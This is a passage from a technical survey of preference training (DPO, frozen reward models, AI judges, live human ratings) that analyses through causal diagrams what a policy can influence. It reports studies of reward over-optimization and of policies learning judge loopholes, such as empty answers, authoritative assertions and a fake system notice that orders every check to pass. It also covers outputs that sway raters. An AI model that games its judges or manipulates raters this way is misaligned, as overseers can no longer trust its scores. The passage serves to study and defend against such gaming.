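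In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example with three possible responses. The dataset compares the first two responses twice, with opposite labels. The policy minimizes the loss if it splits its probability evenly between these two responses, but also if it puts all its probability on the third. They then trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made both of the compared sequences less likely.

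### Inherited errors

After training, the policy in the example gives the wrong answer B about twice as often as A. The raters made this mistake before the run, and nothing the policy did could change their labels. The policy therefore learns the error but has no incentive to cause it. Training can also exaggerate the error. With β = 0.1 instead of 0.25, the same 60% preference would raise the odds of B over A to about 24 to 1.

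A rater may have preferred a stored output because it was misleading. DPO still makes that output more likely, so a policy can learn misleading habits from fixed data. But training can't find even more misleading variants by trial and error, because nobody rates the policy's new outputs.

A policy trained on fixed preferences can still exaggerate a bias in the data. Preference datasets often favor long answers, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that DPO amplifies this bias. In their own tests, length explained more of the variation in implicit scores for a model with 1 billion parameters than for larger ones. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent over-optimization, in which further training on a proxy lowers true quality.

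### Over-optimization without a separate scorer

Over-optimization is best known from training against a reward model, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. DPO has no separate reward model whose flaws a policy could exploit, so one might expect it to avoid the problem.

To test this, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven values of the drift penalty β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, quality first rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the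 largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO.

Neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons that the implicit scores ranked correctly predicted summary quality well. This makes sense if the loss leaves the probabilities of most outputs undetermined, because a policy can then fit the comparisons better while probability moves to worse outputs that aren't in them. The result resembles reward gaming because the training measure improves without the intended result, but the policy has not generated outputs and learned from their scores.

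Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show how harmful the shift can be in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The update follows the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two words. Because "No" and "Never" are similar, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of their shared meaning, and the remainder can point toward a word with the opposite meaning.

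The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the comparisons whose two outputs had the most similar internal representations reduced the problem. No rater had preferred the harmful answers, so neither a labeling error nor influence over raters explains the result.

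A fall in the probability of preferred outputs is not always a bad sign, and it is more important to know which outputs become more likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found such a fall on test data as well as training data, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that summaries at first improved while the probability fell. They argue that some fall should be expected, since developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred outputs and any movement away from that policy tends to make those outputs less likely.

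### The same loss on fixed and fresh outputs

If the problem comes from outputs that the data don't cover, training on the policy's current outputs should help. Tang and colleagues tested this with the two-branch experiment described earlier, which applied the same loss to stored and to fresh outputs.

The experiment used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness sets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The policies and the frozen preference model that ranked the fresh outputs each had 770 million parameters. The "golden" model that stood in for human judgment had 11 billion. It compared each trained policy's outputs with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

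In both branches, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The on-policy branch reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same distance from the start. Its lead was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. The comparison favored the fixed-data branch in one respect, because the team pooled that branch's results from many settings but used only one set for the on-policy branch.

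Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage:** The on-policy branch may simply see more varied outputs. The team saved all of its outputs and labels, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them as a fixed dataset. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data.
- **Quality:** The stored outputs may be too poor. Training on pairs from the final on-policy models, which had very high win rates, produced only slight gains over the starting policy.
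- **Accuracy as a judge:** The frozen preference model did classify comparisons more accurately than the policies. But a policy's own accuracy was a poor guide to its writing. The on-policy models wrote better answers while classifying the original comparisons correctly less than half the time.
- **The loss:** The team replaced the contrastive loss with plain imitation of the winning output. The gap persisted on most datasets. With this loss, however, shuffled on-policy data worked about as well as fresh data, so coverage may matter more here.
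- **Model size:** Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

Including at least one output from the starting policy in each pair helped, so that the data were close to on-policy when training began. The order of the data mattered too. When the team replayed the saved stream in its original order, the new policy went through the same updates as the original one, apart from numerical noise. Shuffling the stream did harm only when it was heavy.

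The replay also shows why you can't tell from a training log what a policy could influence. The two runs have the same updates but different causal diagrams. Changing the original policy halfway through would have changed its later outputs and labels, while the same change to the second policy would have left its data unchanged.

### Why fixed data fall short

Later work offers several explanations for the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. DPO doesn't compute this penalty directly, and its loss restrains the policy only through the outputs in the data. Part of the loss has the same effect as the penalty when those outputs come from the current policy. When they come from the reference policy instead, this stops being true as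 the current policy moves away from it, and the same part of the loss can push probability toward outputs outside the data.

They weight each comparison by how much more or less likely its two outputs have become since the start of training, and cap the weight. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a weak drift penalty, earlier methods typically peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version kept improving or leveled off. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

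This weighting adds an arrow to the diagram because the policy's probabilities now affect how much each stored comparison counts. If the policy were trained to change the weights, it could lower its loss by making the outputs in difficult comparisons unlikely. The method only multiplies each update by the weight, so it does not train the policy to change the weight. Even so, the weights shrank during training, and fewer and fewer examples drove the updates.

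Another explanation is that a fixed sample contains too little information. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that learns only from comparisons of the starting policy's outputs needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. Here C is a coverage number that is larger when the starting policy rarely produces the kinds of outputs the best policy would. DPO with fresh outputs in each round needs only about C · log(1/ε), because each improved policy produces more informative comparisons. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is 4.6 · C comparisons instead of 10,000 · C. The proof assumes a simple class of policies and labels that follow the true preferences exactly, so it does not account for any harm from letting a policy influence its labels. Kim and colleagues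 also show that a carefully designed sampling plan, fixed before training, can remove the dependence on C and converge in two rounds.

DPO can also make poor use of its data. It has the same ideal solution as reward-model training, but Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this equivalence can fail when the models are imperfect. With unlimited data, reward-model training does better if the policy network can't represent the best policy, and DPO does better if the reward model can't represent the true reward. For the limited-data case, they construct a task whose true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can learn this reward from a number of comparisons that grows with k · log d, while DPO needs a number that grows with d. In their experiments on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons,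 reward models also did better when data were scarce.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make training on fixed data safer. DPO treats its reward estimate as exact, so it can learn a policy worse than others that the data cover well, unless the data cover every policy it might learn. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the dataset and scores each output by the lowest of their reward estimates. In the running example, C would gain much only if all of these policies favored it. The method improved on DPO in models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, although the proof covers only a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses. It seems less likely to help if the policies share an error, for example because they all start from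 the same model and confuse C with B.

None of these remedies gives the policy's outputs a way to affect labels, but refreshing the data does.

### When the data are not really fixed

Whether a dataset counts as fixed depends on where its outputs came from and what happens after training. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, contains outputs from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. If a developer trains an unrelated model on it once, that model has not influenced the data, though it may learn faults from the models that produced the outputs.

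The situation is different when an earlier version of the same model wrote the outputs. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes training a model to carry out research tasks, is an example. The developers had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. They removed pairs without a clear winner and trained the same model on the remaining 21,000 or so with DPO.

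The model's earlier outputs can then affect its current updates through the labels in the dataset. If an earlier output won by misleading its judge, the update makes the model more likely to write such outputs, so training reinforces the model's own effect on the judge. But this happens only once, and only for outputs that the earlier version produced. In the running example, where C has a probability of 0.01, about 2% of pairs from the starting policy would contain it. Nothing the model learns during the run can change the labels.

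Rebuilding the dataset after each run removes that limit. In iterative DPO, the trained model writes new outputs, a judge labels them, and the next run trains on the result. Each run still uses a fixed dataset, but a policy can now influence the next policy through the labeled outputs it contributes. Tang and colleagues conclude that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated stream of data is effectively an online one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that such training is still limited by what the model produces, which is the sampling condition from the previous section.

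Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much performance improves when the copy of the model that writes the outputs is updated more often. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using an answer checker to label math outputs and a frozen reward model to label responses to open-ended instructions.

| Updates to the copy | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
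| Never after the start | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Most of the benefit came from updating the copy at all, and updating it after every step added little. Letting new outputs affect the labels also had side effects. On open-ended instructions, answers tended to grow longer when the copy was updated, because the reward model favored length. The team allowed for this by using length-adjusted scores to choose among saved versions of the model. The version trained on instructions alone, with updates after every step, also dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% on the math test.

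A policy trained on a fixed dataset can still influence which of its saved versions developers keep. Barla and colleagues warn that loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable guide to when to stop DPO, because it only loosely reflects the quality of the model's outputs. Developers therefore have good reason to judge the outputs directly. If they keep the version whose outputs score best, they are selecting among whole policies, as described in the previous section, and may favor one that misleads the judge.

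| How developers use the data | Path from the model's outputs |
|---|---|
| One run on other models' outputs | None |
| One run on an earlier version's outputs | Earlier outputs → labels → current updates |
| New dataset after each run, frozen judge | Outputs → labels → next dataset → next policy |
| New dataset after each run, human raters | The same, plus outputs → rater's state → later labels |
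| Choice among trained versions by their outputs | Outputs → judge's score → version kept |

When the judge is frozen, the model can affect which labels it receives but not the standard used to assign them. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on the same AI judge's signals can still lead to overfitting or degenerate outputs. If people label each new dataset instead, the model's outputs can also change the raters' standards.

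## What can a policy influence when a frozen reward model or AI judge scores it?

While a policy trains against a frozen scorer, its outputs can affect the reward, but they can't affect the scorer's parameters, the labels used to train it, or the people who gave those labels. The policy can still game the scorer by producing outputs that score higher than they should. The extent of this gaming depends on which of the scorer's errors the policy encounters, and in recent experiments researchers have begun to predict it before training starts.

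### The diagram

Two chains of arrows meet at the reward:

- earlier raters' state → labels → dataset → scorer's parameters → reward
- policy → output → reward

The prompt also has arrows to the output and the reward, and the selection step has an arrow to the dataset. The diagram is adapted from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 diagram of reward modeling but omits the arrows from actions to feedback.

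No directed path runs from the output to the scorer's parameters, the labels, the dataset, the selection step or the raters, so the policy has no instrumental control incentive on any of them. This holds however capable the policy is, provided the diagram doesn't omit a real path of influence. An output can't edit the scorer if a program only reads and scores it, but an agent that runs code on the same machine might be able to. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. Freezing a scorer therefore requires secure access controls as well as fixed parameters.

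The arrow from output to reward has to stay, since training could not reward good answers without it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits this arrow into two routes, one through the features that people's preferences depend on and the other through unwanted features such as length or flattery. A policy can game the reward through the second route, for example by padding the solution to a math problem, which might raise the reward without improving the solution. Both routes are directed paths to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive on both kinds of feature. To tell which features are unwanted, one has to know what people care about, which the arrows alone don't show.

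The answer about credit is also yes, because the update credits each output with its own reward. The policy keeps sampling new outputs, so it can produce high-scoring ones that no rater has seen. With a frozen scorer, such an output can become more likely because it scored well, whereas with fixed data this could happen only as a side effect of how the model generalizes.

### What happens to answers A, B and C

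Suppose developers train a reward model on the comparisons from the running example. If we set the accurate answer A's score to 0, the confident, wrong answer B scores 0.405, which reproduces B's 60% win rate. No comparison includes C, the answer with the invented source, so C's score depends on how the reward model generalizes. Suppose C scores 1.5, perhaps because raters elsewhere in the dataset liked answers that cited real sources.

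The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/0.25):

- A: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70
- B: 0.29 × 5.06 = 1.47
- C: 0.01 × 403 = 4.03

Dividing by the total of 6.20 gives 11% for A, 24% for B and 65% for C. C, which no person has judged, is now the most common answer. Its rarity at the start does little to prevent this, because its lead of 1.5 points over A multiplies its odds against A by 403. Any score above about 1.34 would make C more likely than A and B together.

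The result also depends on the drift penalty. Raters who saw C might believe the source or might notice that it doesn't exist. Suppose they would notice, and would give C a score of −1:

| Drift penalty β | A | B | C | Average score from the reward model | Average score from raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 0.133 | 0.108 |
| 1.5 | 63.2% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 0.176 | 0.115 |
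| 0.5 | 45.1% | 42.0% | 12.9% | 0.364 | 0.041 |
| 0.25 | 11.3% | 23.7% | 65.0% | 1.072 | −0.554 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.499 | −0.999 |

The table shows a small example of over-optimization. The reward model's average rises all the way down the table, while the raters' average rises slightly as the policy moves mostly from A to B, then falls as the policy shifts to C.

These are the best possible policies, and real training may not reach them. If C had started with a probability of one in a million, the best policy for β = 0.1 would still give it 16%. But training could move toward that policy only if it happened to sample C.

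### How far over-optimization goes

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human raters, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, froze the models, and optimized policies against them while tracking the gold score.

They optimized in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these formulas:

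- Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Both a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gain peaked later and higher. The team worked out the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

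More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked in quality at almost the same KL divergence. The drift penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

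Random noise in the scores doesn't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing high-scoring outputs then selects partly for quality and partly for favorable noise, in proportion to their variances. True quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. For it to fall, the reward model must make a different kind of error, such as misscoring a whole type of answer that the policy can learn to write.

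Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), further drift can't bring further gains, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide it. The model treats the quality of each output as independent of the others, so an output that appears in no comparison has only average expected quality, whatever score a reward model gives it. Answer C is in that position, although real reward models can sometimes generalize correctly to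 such outputs.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns to data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth over this range, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best quality they could achieve. With noisy labels the fit was slightly worse, and a plain logarithm fit about as well. They selected or reweighted stored outputs instead of training a policy, so we don't yet know whether reinforcement learning runs follow the same law. The formula limits only the best achievable gain and doesn't predict how far quality falls once a policy goes past the peak.

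### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

Developers often choose a scorer by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that this accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the scorer works in training. The researchers trained AI judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The researchers then froze each judge and used it to train policies with DPO on fresh pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the reference for quality.

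The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked higher. Across all eight, policies trained by verdict-only judges peaked an average of 126 points higher on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

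The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reference judge was itself verdict-only and from the same model family, so it may have shared the other verdict-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, the verdict-only side won just 42 of 80 comparisons. Raychev and colleagues avoided the difference in training methods by comparing saved versions of a single reasoning judge. A version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later one that was 82.3% accurate, though again by the same reference judge's standard.

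A policy that the reference rated highly could still have other problems. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

Some of these results differ from earlier findings. Under a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the largest policy peaked after about 130 training steps, a medium one after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the 460-step run. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to when quality peaked, but they measured KL divergence, not steps. The two results would be consistent if larger policies drift further with each step. Raychev and colleagues also got higher reference ratings when they weakened the drift penalty, with the peak rising from about 378 points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. These runs lasted only 260 steps, and longer ones might have shown a decline. A weak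 penalty lets a policy move further toward both good and bad outputs, so its effect depends on which outputs the judge overrates and when the run ends.

### Which flaws a policy finds

Testing a judge in advance can show which bad answers it accepts, but not which of them a policy will learn to produce. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show that two measurements can predict which one a policy will learn first. They studied AI judges that compare an answer to a math problem with a reference answer. Many such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a single opening brace or just the words "Thought process:".

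A policy can learn such a trick only if it produces the trick and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates. Propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the trick, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it as correct. Multiplied by the 256 responses in each training step, the product gives the trick's exposure, or the expected number of rewarded uses per step:

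exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

In one run, for example, 2.1% of the starting policy's responses merely asserted authoritatively that the answer was correct. The judge accepted this trick 61% of the time, so the exposure was 3.3. Only 0.6% of responses used another trick, a vague explanation of why the answer was right. The judge accepted that trick 90% of the time, but the exposure was just 1.35. As predicted, the policy went on to exploit the first trick.

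The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never produced such answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses used any of the 14 families of tricks studied. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the tricks to a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each trick made up 0.3% of the examples for one starting policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, and the order varied between tricks. This separated each trick's propensity from its false-positive rate, which depends only on the judge.

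The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each scored six runs, three on hard problems and three on easy ones. The other three, held back to test whether the predictions carried over, each scored three runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls that used hard problems, the most vulnerable judge and fine-tuning data without tricks. Every run trained for 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The team counted a trick as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers that used it rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

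The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 runs, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In five of those 12 runs, that trick had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten more runs. In six, they added only two tricks, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure had either the lower propensity or the lower false-positive rate. In the other four, they repeated earlier runs but blocked one trick with a rule.

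| Runs | With exploitation | Exposure named the first trick | False-positive rate alone did | Propensity alone did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Two tricks added | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One trick blocked | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Exposure also predicted when the policy began exploiting a trick. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took, as one would expect if a trick has to be rewarded a certain number of times first. In the main runs, the policy never began exploiting a trick with an exposure below 1.92.

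Higher overall accuracy did not protect a judge from being exploited. A fine-tuned version of one judge classified the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

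None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some tricks there had exposures as high as 9.4. The likely reason is the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes eight answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, an accepted answer gets a weight of

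√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a weight of about 1.9, and about 64% on easy problems, which gives a weight of 0.7. A successful trick therefore moved the policy about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. The easy problems also came from a different mix of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

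None of the three control runs led to exploitation either. The judge had the same flaws in these runs as in its others, but the policy hardly ever produced an answer that would have revealed them.

Exposure measured at the start predicts only the first trick to spread. In six runs, a second trick spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Three of these second tricks, all in runs with two added tricks, had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first trick fills most of a group, it earns little more than the group's average. A trick that the judge accepts more often can then spread, if the policy still produces it.

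All 36 main runs have essentially the same causal diagram, with an open path from the output through the judge's verdict to the reward, so the diagram can't explain why only 12 of them led to exploitation. The experiment adds three factors that the diagram leaves out. Propensity is how often the policy takes the path, the false-positive rate is how often the judge rewards it for doing so, and the makeup of the group determines how much credit each success gets. In the running example, answer C would appear about 2.6 times in 256 responses. If a judge accepted it three-quarters of the time, its exposure would be 1.92, the lowest starting exposure of any trick that took off in the main runs. Some second tricks in the other runs started lower, so 1.92 is not a firm threshold, and the figure will differ in other set-ups. For a reward model, which gives graded scores, one would have to replace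 the false-positive rate with a measure of how much the model overrates the answer.

One can calculate exposure only for known tricks, and a low value reflects the current policy, which may change, whereas a missing path in the path test rules out an incentive for any policy. The evidence for exposure comes from one small model solving math problems with integer answers, with tricks the team had planted. A larger model could find tricks outside the 14 families. Still, the experiment supports the earlier suggestion that some models finish training without learning a reward hack only because they never tried it.

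### What an AI judge sees

A reward model usually reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. An AI judge reads whatever its developers put in its prompt, which may include a scoring guide, a reference answer, a competing answer, earlier scores or messages from other programs. The judge's parameters are fixed, but this context can change between calls. The diagram therefore needs another node for the judge's context, with an arrow to the reward. What developers put in that context determines which paths are open.

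The output is always part of the context, and it can contain text that reads like an instruction. Several of the tricks that Lyu and colleagues studied work this way, including a fake system notice that every check must return a positive verdict. One judge accepted it on 30% of problems. A reward model can overrate such text too, but an AI judge works by following written instructions, so an output can also mislead it by imitating them. Less obvious changes in wording can also sway a judge. Wahi's field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an agent's prompt to match a judge's favored vocabulary, which raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the agent any better at finding defects.

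Earlier scores open a longer path. Suppose a model revises its answer after a first attempt, and the judge of the second attempt can see the first score. The diagram then contains this path:

first output → first score → judge's context → second score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the last part of it. They had eight language models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 and collected about 185,000 usable responses. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In another, it also saw a note giving the attempt number and a previous score, which the team had drawn at random from below the passing mark of 4.

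Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when a note reported a previous score, though two of the seven shifted by less than 0.1 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. A closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text found that including the note made a large difference, but changing the score in it made little. The note also said that the text was a revision, so the previous score may not account for the whole effect.

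The team also tried two remedies on GPT-4.1, a warning to ignore the note and an instruction to reason step by step, but neither reduced the drop on one summary. In a separate test on business messages, where the note contained a wrong label, the judge's accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points without a warning and didn't change with one. A warning may therefore help in some tasks, but developers would have to test it in each. Leaving out the earlier score prevents it from influencing the judge at all.

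Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't train a policy against these judges, so the study shows that context can change a fixed judge's scores but not that a policy would learn to use this. All the earlier scores were low, and we can't assume that high ones would raise later scores as much as low ones lowered them. A policy would also get credit for the effect only if training rewarded its first answer for the second score as well as the first. A high first score could then increase the policy's reward both directly and by raising the second score.

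### Scorers that change without new human labels

Some scorers change during training even without new judgments. One reason to change them is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data from the starting policy may not solve this. A reward model too simple to represent people's preferences exactly must score some outputs wrongly. Training leaves those errors on outputs the starting policy rarely produces, but the current policy may produce such outputs often.

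Their method retrains the reward model on the same labels but, like the weighted version of DPO by Nguyen and colleagues, gives more weight to comparisons whose outputs have become more likely since the start of training. The weight of a comparison is

π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x) / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. Such ratios can become extremely large or small, and the team therefore raises them to the power 0.001 in its language-model experiments, which brings most weights close to 1.

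This opens a path that a truly frozen scorer doesn't have:

policy → selection step → scorer's parameters → later rewards

As in standard RLHF, the policy gets no credit for its effect on the later scorer. It could still drift toward outputs that the reweighted model mistakenly scores highly.

On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, two rounds of reweighting raised the win rate against the dataset's own summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as scored by a gold reward model. Much of the benefit comes from the method's other change, which resets the drift penalty each round so that it measures distance from the latest policy. In a test with one run per variant, ordinary training reached 59.6%, adding only the penalty reset reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

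In the running example, reweighting can't provide a judgment of C because every comparison is between A and B. These comparisons all get the same weight, so the gap between A and B stays at 0.405. In a larger dataset, giving more weight to comparisons of answers with sources might correct C's score. If it doesn't, resetting the drift penalty makes the error's effect worse. With the same scores and β, starting a second round from the policy that gives C 65% raises C's probability to 99.5%.

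Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that samples new outputs from the policy, adds synthetic labels and retrains the reward model on them. The policy's outputs can then affect the reward model's parameters through its training data, although no person judges them. The team's own version of this method had a win rate of 57.1% on the same task, lower than ordinary training, but the rate varied widely between runs.

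Self-rewarding models go further. Here the same language model writes the outputs and grades them, and training on the grades changes both abilities. If developers freeze a copy of the model as the judge for a whole run, this is ordinary training against a frozen AI judge. If the current model does the grading, every update to the policy also changes the scorer:

output → grade → updated model → later grades

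In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this process is influenceable, because the reward function depends on what the model has done as well as on facts about what people want. Training doesn't give any output credit for its effect on the next judge, but the effect still occurs. If learning to write answers like C also makes the model grade them more generously, their lead grows from round to round, and with β = 0.25 every extra 0.1 points of lead multiplies their odds by about 1.5. Training could instead make the model a better judge and shrink the lead. The diagram allows both outcomes. In both cases, the process still lacks a person's judgment of C, which only new human labels can provide.

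## What changes when people rate the policy's new outputs?

When people rate the policy's newest outputs during training, those outputs can affect all six feedback nodes. An output can influence its own label and, through that label, the dataset and the next scorer. It can also change the standards its rater applies to later outputs. Fresh ratings let developers correct a scorer that overrates answers nobody had checked, but they also add people's mistakes about those answers, including mistakes the answers themselves cause.

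### The diagram over two rounds

Each round needs its own copy of every variable in the diagram. In round one, the policy writes an output, a rater judges it, and the judgment becomes a label. In round two, the updated policy writes new outputs for people to judge. The first output can affect rewards along three paths, where the small numbers show the round:

- **Within the round:** output₁ → rater's judgment₁ → label₁ → reward₁
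- **Through the data:** output₁ → label₁ → dataset → scorer₂ → reward₂
- **Through the rater:** output₁ → rater's state₂ → label₂ → later rewards

The first path exists only if developers use the rating itself as the reward. Otherwise the current scorer supplies the reward, as in the frozen set-up, and the rating has no effect until developers update the scorer.

The 2019 diagram of reward modeling already contains the path through the data if we add a node for the reward model's parameters. The path through the rater needs one more arrow, from an output to a person's later judgments. *REALab* (2020), which presents an environment for studying tampering, gives a reason to add this arrow: an automated assistant's actions might influence its user's future feedback, so that the user comes to approve of actions they would not have endorsed at first.

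This influence matters most if the same people rate in several rounds. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reviewed their workforce, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The team chose those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied dialogues and worked with them for the rest of the project, so they saw outputs from successive versions of the model.

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an idealized agent whose reward depends directly on what the user wants. The user's feedback informs the agent about those wants but has no direct effect on the reward. Preference training can't assume this because it computes every reward from feedback, whether from a new label or from a scorer trained on old ones. Its learning process is therefore influenceable, and it is also riggable if the policy can change what the scorer learns on average.

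### Two ways to turn a rating into a reward

A live rating can serve directly as the reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model Tab this way, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

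0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model mainly cut suggestions they would have rejected.

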